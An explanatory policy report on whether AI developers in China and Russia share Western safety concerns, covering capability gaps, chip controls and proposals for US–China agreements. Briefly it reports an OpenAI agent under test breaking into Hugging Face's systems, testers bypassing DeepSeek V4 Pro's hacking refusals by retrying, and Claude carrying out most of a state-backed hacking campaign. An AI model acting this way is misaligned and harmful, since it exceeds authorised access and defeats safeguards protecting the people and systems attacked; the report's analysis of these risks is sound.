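# Whether AI developers in China and Russia share Western safety concerns, and what follows for US and Western policy

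## Who builds advanced AI in China and Russia, and what "safety" means there

Governments and AI companies in the United States and Europe disagree about how fast advanced AI should develop. Part of the disagreement is over whether developers in China, and to a lesser degree Russia, would slow down if American or European developers did. That depends on who those developers are, how close they are to matching the leading American companies, and what they and their governments mean by "safety".

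In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. A day after Amodei spoke, a reporter in Ireland asked President Donald Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump played down the need for checks and did not want to cede the American lead to China (ABC News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He said the United States was ahead and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026).

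Two days later Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made the argument more directly, saying that the US could not have a moratorium on AI development without losing its competitive edge to China. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited the remark from Reuters and included responses from several Chinese experts, who saw both American camps as trying to contain China.

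Johnson's argument assumes that Chinese developers would carry on through a moratorium, because the United States would lose its lead only if they did. Some observers doubt that Beijing is the less cautious party. In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### The developers

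A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American companies have built every model at the very top since 2023. The leading American developers mostly keep their models closed, so customers can use them only through the company's own service. Many Chinese developers instead publish open weights, which are the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's output). Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot undo the release. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code.

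Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, counted more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful models openly. The Chinese names that matter most here are these:

- DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. Its R1 model shocked investors in January 2025 and set off the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, at the chipmaker Nvidia. DeepSeek V4 Pro followed in 2026.
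- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, which makes the Qwen models. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.
- Moonshot AI, a startup that makes the Kimi models. It launched Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, in October. At launch the newer model ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, as Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported.
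- Z.ai, a startup formerly named Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026 and GLM-5.3 in August.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which also runs the Doubao chatbot.
- Tencent, the owner of the messaging service WeChat, which makes the Hunyuan models.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute that builds models and also studies their risks.

Russia has two developers of note. Sber, a state-owned bank, makes GigaChat, and Yandex, the country's largest search company, makes the YandexGPT models.

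### How large the gap is

In the most recent general comparison, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best models that American companies offer to the public. In hacking skill, the gap was about six months.

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka took each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale, and found the first day a public closed model had reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows daily between Chinese releases and drops when the next one arrives, so any single figure depends partly on when it was measured.

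Other groups used other tests. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes an estimate based on the length of tasks that models can complete. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields, including mathematics and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), looks only at hacking, as does Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI.

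| Source | Measure | Models behind the frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis Progress Index (general ability) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index (general ability) | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | The same index | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
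| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | Open-weight models | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Epoch's index of hacking ability | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about two months behind the American frontier, while CAISI, which included non-public tests, put the gap at eight months. Developers can tune a model to public tests, knowingly or not, but have far less chance to do so with hidden ones. Because CAISI works for the government of one of the two competitors, its estimate warrants caution. But it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule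 out a faulty setup.

Kimi K3's performance also depends on the skill tested. It took first place in a ranking of web-page code based on human preferences but did far worse on very hard mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

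Some estimates measure how far Chinese models trail US models in test scores, as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) relayed a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate for June in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put the gap at about 3 percent in October. These percentages don't show how far behind China is in time, since a few points may take weeks or a year to gain.

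These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the real American lead longer. The lead could also be shorter, because Chinese developers may well hold strong models privately, as the security expert Alex Stamos told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Axios also reported an estimate of six to nine months from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and the view of others that China still lacks the computing power to compete at the frontier. The argument about a moratorium depends on the lead's order of magnitude. If Chinese developers kept their present pace, an American pause of three to eight months would use up the public lead on most of these measures.

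Russia is far behind the United States and China in AI. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, described GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, especially the state sector, and blamed Russia's lag on the war in Ukraine, sanctions, the emigration of specialists and weak legal institutions. Kiselev did not estimate the lag in months, but no Russian model appeared in a list of the 25 highest-scoring open-weight models that Meinhardt and colleagues published in December 2025. Of those models, 23 were Chinese, one was French and one was American. A Russian refusal to slow down would therefore affect the capability race much less than a Chinese one.

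### Three different dangers

Western discussions of AI safety mostly concern two dangers. The first is misuse, in which people use a model to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. The second is loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

Open weights make misuse harder to prevent. The developer of a closed model can watch for abuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI points out that the developer of an open model gives up these options permanently, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The gap in hacking ability is therefore also a warning period. Within several months of a new capability appearing in a closed American model, anyone with enough computing power may be able to run an open model with something similar.

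Chinese regulators add a third concern, content security, which means keeping AI output within political and social limits set by the Communist Party. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, described a content security standard from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of online content and AI services. The standard requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it every month. It lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity.

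Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programs for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work in preserving the traditions of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's named some and also praised the government's efforts. A Western safety team would probably count the first two answers as failures, but the sample questions Colville examined place Uyghur cultural preservation under threats to national unity.

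The phrase "human control" presents the same difficulty. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese vision in which AI stays under human control and never trains itself into a superintelligence that escapes it. This is very close to the Western worry about loss of control. Chatham House adds that in China "human control" effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. Both readings can be true, because a government that insists on commanding its AI systems has its own reasons to fear losing control of them.

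### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Food safety is *shipin anquan* and national security is *guojia anquan*. Russian does the same with *bezopasnost*, which appears in the ordinary phrase for workplace safety, *tekhnika bezopasnosti*, and in the name of the Federal Security Service. English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and unintended harm, and "security" for attackers and threats to the state, so a translator into English has to make a distinction that the Chinese or Russian writer did not have to make.

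In December 2024 China's leading AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, a word that can be translated as "safety" or "security". The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei and a ByteDance subsidiary. "Safety" suggests that they promised to keep their models from causing harm or escaping control, while "security" suggests a promise to protect their systems from intruders and, in the Chinese setting, to keep output acceptable to the state. The official English text used both words, "safety and security".

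Western analysts disagree about what that pledge shows. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace saw in it a surprising consensus between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. Colville objects that 10 of the 17 signatories also helped to write the CAC standard, and infers that the pledge mainly reflects the Party's idea of *anquan*, which puts political security first. The overlap shows that these companies knew the official meaning and worked with it, but they may also have had other dangers in mind, and Colville accepts that Chinese companies have varying safety tests of their own. Readers can tell which danger a company meant only from the surrounding text or from what the company does afterwards.

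### Four things that "sharing safety concerns" can mean

Even when the danger is clear, the claim that Chinese or Russian developers "share Western safety concerns" can mean four different things, each with its own kind of evidence:

1. Saying the risk is real. The evidence is speeches, papers and signed pledges.
2. Acting on the risk in development. The evidence is testing before release, safeguards that work, and abilities left out or releases held back.
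3. Being required by the state to act on it. The evidence is laws, binding standards and penalties.
4. Being willing to keep an agreement about it. The evidence is a record of promises kept at some cost, and consent to being checked.

DeepSeek signed the pledge in December 2024, but the version of V4 Pro it released did little to hinder an attacker. When AISI tested V4 Pro in 2026, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals just by trying a few more times. DeepSeek may still have tested the model thoroughly in private.

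Safety practices can also change within months. In July 2026 the British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. By October Moonshot was deliberately limiting Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). This addresses the risk of misuse, but it is not evidence that Moonshot worries about loss of control or would accept a limit on its next model's capabilities.

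State requirements can also differ from what developers believe. A company that trains its chatbot to avoid forbidden topics is obeying the CAC, whatever its engineers think the real dangers are.

Willingness to keep an agreement is the hardest of the four to observe, and it doesn't necessarily follow from the others. A government that finds loss of control far-fetched might still honor a limit on AI development because it expects to fall further behind in an unlimited race. Another might fear loss of control but refuse to sign because it is convinced the other side would cheat. Johnson's claim about a moratorium concerns what China would do if the United States stopped, either on its own or under an agreement. A speech by Xi about AI risk does not refute that claim, nor does a weak safeguard in one Chinese model prove it.

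## The case for outcompeting China

Johnson's claim that China would pull ahead during an American moratorium is one step in a longer argument. In its strongest form, the argument has four premises:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous because of how the Communist Party would use it.
2. Beijing would not stop developing AI if the United States did.
3. Slowing down would therefore hand the lead to China.
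4. Washington can best protect its lead by limiting China's access to advanced chips.

The danger from the Party and the importance of chips do not depend on what Chinese developers think about safety. A careful Chinese company could test its models thoroughly, keep them under firm control and still supply them to the police and the army. Reliable control would make the models more useful to the state. Chinese attitudes do matter to the claims that Beijing would not stop and that slowing down would therefore give China the lead.

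### Winning, or leading for the sake of safety

Supporters of the argument want the lead for different reasons, and they disagree about whether the United States should ever slow down.

Within days of the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump described them as a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, 2026). Johnson opposed both a moratorium and hurried legislation, telling CNN that if Congress raced to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying at an event hosted by the conservative outlet Breitbart that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

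None of the three rejects every safety measure. Trump said the country could put guardrails in place. Johnson wanted "some guardrails" and proposed bringing industry leaders together for one big meeting, ABC News reported. Bessent said AI labs should be accountable for what they create. By November he was describing a dialogue with Beijing about testing models and reporting serious incidents, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. All three object to safety measures that would slow the United States relative to China.

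Anthropic wants the US to be ahead of China in AI partly because a lead would make safety easier. Its *2028* (2026), published in May, describes two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones by 2028, and in the other they are only a few months ahead. The company argues that a close race pushes developers to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind, and that a long lead would relieve both pressures.

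This works only if the leader is willing to give up some of its lead. A country that refuses to slow down, however far ahead it is, gains military and commercial advantages from a 24-month lead but no extra time for safeguards. Four months after the paper appeared, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown while also urging tighter chip controls. Trump and Johnson could accept nearly all of the paper's policies and still refuse to give up any of the lead for safeguards.

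### What the Party would do with a lead

Authoritarian rule has always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish others, and those people can refuse orders or do the work badly. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have already combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. The company also worries about a Chinese military lead, citing its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and chain them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access to it.

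Remler (2026) gives the fullest version of the threat argument in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Remler sorts the dangers into three domains: "kinetic" (military operations, cyberattacks and weapons), "cognitive" (censorship, surveillance, propaganda and espionage) and "economic-technological" (industrial power and other countries' dependence on Chinese products). In each domain, the harm can come from the Chinese state using AI directly or from Chinese models spreading abroad. For example, a foreign company that runs DeepSeek on its own computers sends no data to China, but it still gets a model trained to follow the Chinese Communist Party's line, and it may come to depend on Chinese software.

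Remler argues mainly from law that private companies would serve the state. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work. A separate policy, military-civil fusion, aims to make commercial advances available to the armed forces. Remler concludes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political space to refuse the Party, although practical obstacles slow military adoption.

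Chinese military purchasing records also show growing adoption of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and some units have begun to use them for intelligence tasks. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Senate testimony by Anthropic's head of national security (Chhabra, 2025), describes a hacking campaign that the company detected in September 2025. According to the testimony, a Chinese state-sponsored group directed Claude against about 30 organizations, and the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by itself.

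This is good evidence that the Chinese state would use advanced AI for surveillance, espionage and war. It is less clear how much a lead would add, or how quickly. Anthropic says a government could field a new military capability in "weeks, not years". Remler expects slower progress, because armies have to connect new models to old software and learn when to trust them. Remler also judges Chinese models still too immature for wide military use.

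The hacking campaign also complicates the case for a lead, because the attackers used an American model. A lead doesn't keep a capability from the Chinese state if its hackers can get into the leading developer's systems. Remler argues against measuring the danger by the gap between American and Chinese models at all, because a Chinese model that can run a cyberattack on its own threatens the United States even if a better American model exists.

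Remler's six recommendations follow from that view. They mostly concern finding out what Chinese models can do and warning those at risk:

- The Commerce Department would publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each advanced Chinese release, and a report on China's whole AI sector twice a year. By June 2026 it had published only three assessments, all of them late.
- The government's cybersecurity agency would issue alerts about Chinese models.
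- The Commerce Department would set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers.
- The Energy Department would run classified tests of Chinese models.
- The State Department would meet allies every month to share information.

A government could do all of this whether or not American developers slowed down.

### Whether Beijing would stop

Supporters of competition have ample evidence that China's leaders want to catch up. Chhabra quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "face up to the gap" in AI and "firmly seize the initiative". Remler notes that China's latest five-year plan lists AI first among frontier technologies.

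Those statements describe what China wants while the United States is also racing. They are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an American pause, which could depend on the kind of pause. If the United States stopped alone, China could catch up without giving anything up, and even a government worried about AI might take the opportunity. Johnson's prediction is most plausible in that case. An agreement that bound both countries and let each check on the other would change China's incentives, because the United States would resume development if China carried on. The officials' September remarks give no reason to think that Beijing would refuse or break such an agreement.

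Remler argues that the Party treats AI safety as an instrument of state power. That should make Washington suspicious of Chinese promises it cannot check, though Beijing could still keep an agreement out of self-interest.

Some Chinese commentators similarly doubt American intentions. "No company will actually slow down," the telecom industry analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times in September, according to Qi. Ma thought American companies wanted everyone else to slow down while they kept going. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, said Americans assume other countries will do to them what Americans would do to others.

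### How much of the lead a pause would cost

Suppose the United States is four months ahead and pauses for six. If Chinese developers keep up their usual pace, they end up two months ahead. If they work at half that pace, they gain only three months, and the United States still leads by one. The effect of a pause on the American lead therefore depends on how long the pause lasts and how fast Chinese developers can advance without new American models to follow.

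The supporters' own evidence suggests that Chinese progress would slow somewhat during an American pause. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close partly through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. During a pause, they could keep copying the models already available and might well catch up with them. They would then have no stronger models to copy and would have to develop more advanced ones themselves, with much less computing power than the American companies have.

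The more Chinese developers depend on American models and chips, the less likely they would be to take the lead during a short American pause. A pause of several years would be riskier, because China could use the time to build up its own chip industry. Johnson's warning about a moratorium therefore applies more strongly to a long or open-ended one than to a delay of a few months.

### Why chips

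Developing advanced AI takes skilled people, electricity and large numbers of specialized chips. China has the first two. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States, according to Chhabra, and it produces far more science and engineering graduates. It lacks the chips, which the United States and its allies control. Chhabra called access to chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

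In December 2025 Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed AI chips were about four times as capable as China's best, with production perhaps a hundred times larger. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces computing power equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that without exports of advanced chips to China, the United States would have more than ten times China's computing capacity. Chinese developers also complain about the chip shortage. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in early 2026 that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening".

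Yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only months. Anthropic attributes this to loopholes in export controls, distillation and Chinese talent. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers with advanced chips to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Current rules allow this because they cover the sale of chips but not remote use.

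Another explanation is that following the leader takes much less computing power than leading does, so even well-enforced controls would leave China fairly close behind. Both explanations fit a large gap in chips and a small gap in models. If Washington closed the loopholes, the result would help show which is right, because Anthropic would then expect the American lead to grow to a year or more. Anthropic also has a commercial stake in the answer, because stricter controls would hold back the Chinese developers whose cheaper models compete with its own. But it accepted some cost of its own in September 2025, when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using Claude.

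### The measures so far

The first Trump administration restricted exports to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. It also pressed the Netherlands to block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed much broader controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Chhabra considers the equipment controls more durable than the chip controls, because buyers can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, whereas a full set of tools would let China produce its own for years.

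Washington has since partly loosened the chip controls. In December 2025 Chhabra praised the second Trump administration for refusing to sell China Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's best, and urged it not to allow sales of chips that perform nearly as well, such as the H200. In 2026 the administration approved some H200 sales. When CNBC asked about the approvals in May, Bessent said that he had no knowledge of them and that such decisions belonged to the Commerce Department, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. The approvals are hard to reconcile with his warnings about a Chinese lead, because if a lack of chips is holding China back, each sale narrows the gap that the officials say they want to protect.

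The US government has rarely blacklisted Chinese AI developers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. Remler complained in June 2026 that Washington had sanctioned no Chinese AI developer since 2024, although the same report dates Zhipu's listing to 2025.

By May 2026, action against distillation was still mostly at the proposal stage. The White House science office had issued a memo on it, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill. Anthropic wants Congress to state clearly that large-scale distillation through fraudulent accounts is illegal, and to make it easier for American developers to share information about such attempts. In September Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms were distilling closed American models. He proposed developing more open-source AI in the United States (Revell,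 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). That might win users away from Chinese models, but Chinese developers could also download the American ones.

The newest measure is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, an agreement among allies to protect the AI supply chain. The Financial Times reported in November 2026 that nine governments had signed: the United States, Japan, Australia, Israel, Britain, South Korea, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of that report, the signatories promised to better protect AI technologies that could give other states a military or intelligence advantage if obtained illegally. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*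 (Combs, 2026) also lists Singapore, for a total of ten.

The declaration creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The Netherlands, home of ASML, was not among the first signatories, though an American official expected it to join the following week along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a wider American initiative. Critics call the initiative non-binding and unfocused, Bean notes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. For now the declaration is mainly a framework for later action, and it closes none of the loopholes Anthropic describes.

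### Self-reliance, containment and leverage

Critics argue that the controls give China a stronger reason to build its own chips and so weaken the American position in the long run. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already spending heavily on domestic chipmaking. The Made in China 2025 plan and China's national chip fund both began years before the controls, and Chinese chipmakers remain far behind. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that buying American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

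The early start shows that China wanted its own chip industry regardless of the controls, but the controls may still have made the effort more urgent. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, was compatible with Huawei chips, so at least one leading developer is preparing to rely less on Nvidia. A delay now may be worth a stronger Chinese chip industry later if powerful AI arrives within a few years, as Anthropic expects, but the trade looks much worse if powerful AI is decades away.

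A second objection is that the controls make American safety proposals look like an attempt to hold China back. Chinese state media already describe them that way. Global Times supported its charge of containment by pointing out that the September call for a slowdown came with a demand for tighter chip controls. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the supply chain. State media might say this whatever Washington did, but supporters of the controls do say openly that they want to keep China behind.

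The usual reply is that Beijing will discuss safety seriously only from a weaker position. Anthropic says useful talks are most likely when the United States has a large lead, and Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead. He also spoke there of setting American best practices and values for AI and then rolling them out to the world, which is close to what Chinese critics say they fear.

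Talks began while the public lead was only months, so starting them evidently doesn't require a lead of one or two years. Getting Beijing to accept limits may be harder. The chip shortage could help if Washington offered access to chips in return for limits it could check. However, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that chip controls were not part of the discussion when Bessent proposed in September 2026 that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The controls give Beijing little reason to make concessions if Washington intends to keep them whatever China does about safety.

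## The case for seeking an agreement with China

In September 2026 Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". That month the Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank in Washington, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, which urged American negotiators to ask Beijing directly whether it would discuss pacing. Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. Like other supporters of an agreement, the Center believes that Chinese concern about losing control of AI could be genuine enough to serve as a basis for negotiation.

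### Why rivals might agree

The argument starts from self-interest. An AI system far more capable than people would endanger everyone if it escaped human control, whichever country built it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that every government therefore has a reason to want its rivals' AI to be safe.

The Center for American Progress adds that the Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and that a rogue system that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The Center suspects that Beijing worries less about Chinese developers, which it thinks it can manage, than about an American company rushing out a model under commercial pressure. This is a guess, but a recent incident makes it plausible. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that in July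 2026 an OpenAI agent under test got into Hugging Face's systems, and that an open model from China's Z.ai helped contain it.

Chinese leaders have also publicly acknowledged the danger. In July, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", and prominent Chinese scientists have warned of existential risks. Even so, governments that both want to avoid a disaster can disagree about how likely it is and how much economic growth to give up to prevent it.

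Supporters point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear dangers without trusting each other. The United States shared information about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The academic MacCarthy notes that the two countries also worked together on satellite monitoring and inspection techniques for arms control.

*How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* draws a less hopeful lesson from the same history. In it, McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, says that American and Soviet nuclear negotiators achieved nothing until the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nine months after it, in 1963, the two countries agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have not had a comparable scare. Washington gave up little by sharing safety technology,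 so the precedent supports modest cooperation on AI better than it supports a limit on development.

The last premise is that suspicion between the two countries is self-reinforcing. In a security dilemma, each country's defensive measures look threatening to the other, which responds in kind. Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing to build superintelligence but might feel compelled to if Americans insist that a race is under way. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just after the US government published an AI plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One remark can't show how large the effect is, but it suggests how American rhetoric might weaken the Chinese officials and scientists whom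 supporters of an agreement want to strengthen.

### From shared testing to a halt

"Agreement" covers very different demands. In rough order of how much they would ask of Beijing, the main proposals are these:

- MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want government experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks. Neither side would make its own precautions conditional on the other's. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) would also start with tests for extreme risks.
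- Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes emergency contact points, incident reporting and voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao wants agreed "red lines" on AI in nuclear command systems, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
- Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that advises Chinese developers and government bodies on safety. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, Tse discussed shared red lines, common methods of managing risk and joint preparation for emergencies.
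- The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone", an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants a binding international halt to the development of superintelligence.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out how MIRI's halt would work. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. (Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.) The agreement would also restrict research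 on better algorithms, because developers could otherwise make models more capable without using more computing power.

The United States and China would lead the governing council, and each could use its own intelligence services to look for cheating. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues admit that the plan would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify these drawbacks, but acknowledge that the political will for the plan does not yet exist.

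MIRI agrees with Speaker Johnson about what would happen if the United States stopped alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. They therefore propose an agreement that also binds China.

The proposals also differ in how concerned China would have to be to accept them. Beijing could exchange test methods to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, even if it thought loss of control unlikely. Pacing would require it to accept slower progress, and a halt would require it to give up models with obvious commercial and military value, perhaps for decades. Evidence that Chinese officials would welcome safety talks is therefore weak evidence that they would accept a halt.

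Support for talks crosses party lines in Washington. Senators Andy Kim, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, told Semafor in May 2026 that they were open to dialogue, while Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, feared it would lead to theft of intellectual property. An article in Townhall (2026), a conservative outlet, favored competition with guardrails against a narrow set of dangers.

Some supporters of an agreement have backgrounds in national security. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe a trip to Shanghai and Beijing that April to discuss loss of control over AI. Kelly is a retired FBI agent and Beall a former Pentagon AI official. They came home convinced there was a basis for structured talks, though they reported no specific commitment from the people they met.

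### MIRI's list of favorable statements

MIRI also publishes the best-known collection of evidence that China might agree, a short memo called *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI first published it in April and revised it in July and October. The October version has 13 entries, with quotations from Xi, other officials, a standards committee and several scholars. According to the memo, the statements demonstrate a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

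The memo shows that senior Chinese figures have said these things, which refutes the claim that nobody in the Chinese government takes loss of control seriously. It can't show how often officials express such concerns or how they weigh them against other goals, because MIRI chose quotations that support one view.

Eight of the 13 entries come from the Chinese state or its representatives, seven of them from international meetings or diplomatic documents. The eighth, a September 2026 framework from TC260, the committee that writes China's AI safety standards, warns that AI may improve itself beyond human control. The scientist Yi Zeng appears in four of the other five entries. No entry quotes a company that builds frontier models, and no official offers to slow China's AI development.

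MIRI's revisions improved the memo in some ways. The July version introduced a quotation from Xi by saying he had warned that AI "could escape human control", which went slightly beyond his words; the October version omits that introduction. The April version cited The Economist's account of a 2024 Party meeting whose official report called for monitoring AI safety. Deleting that citation may have weakened the case, because a domestic Party document, even reported secondhand, is probably better evidence of Beijing's priorities than a speech in Davos.

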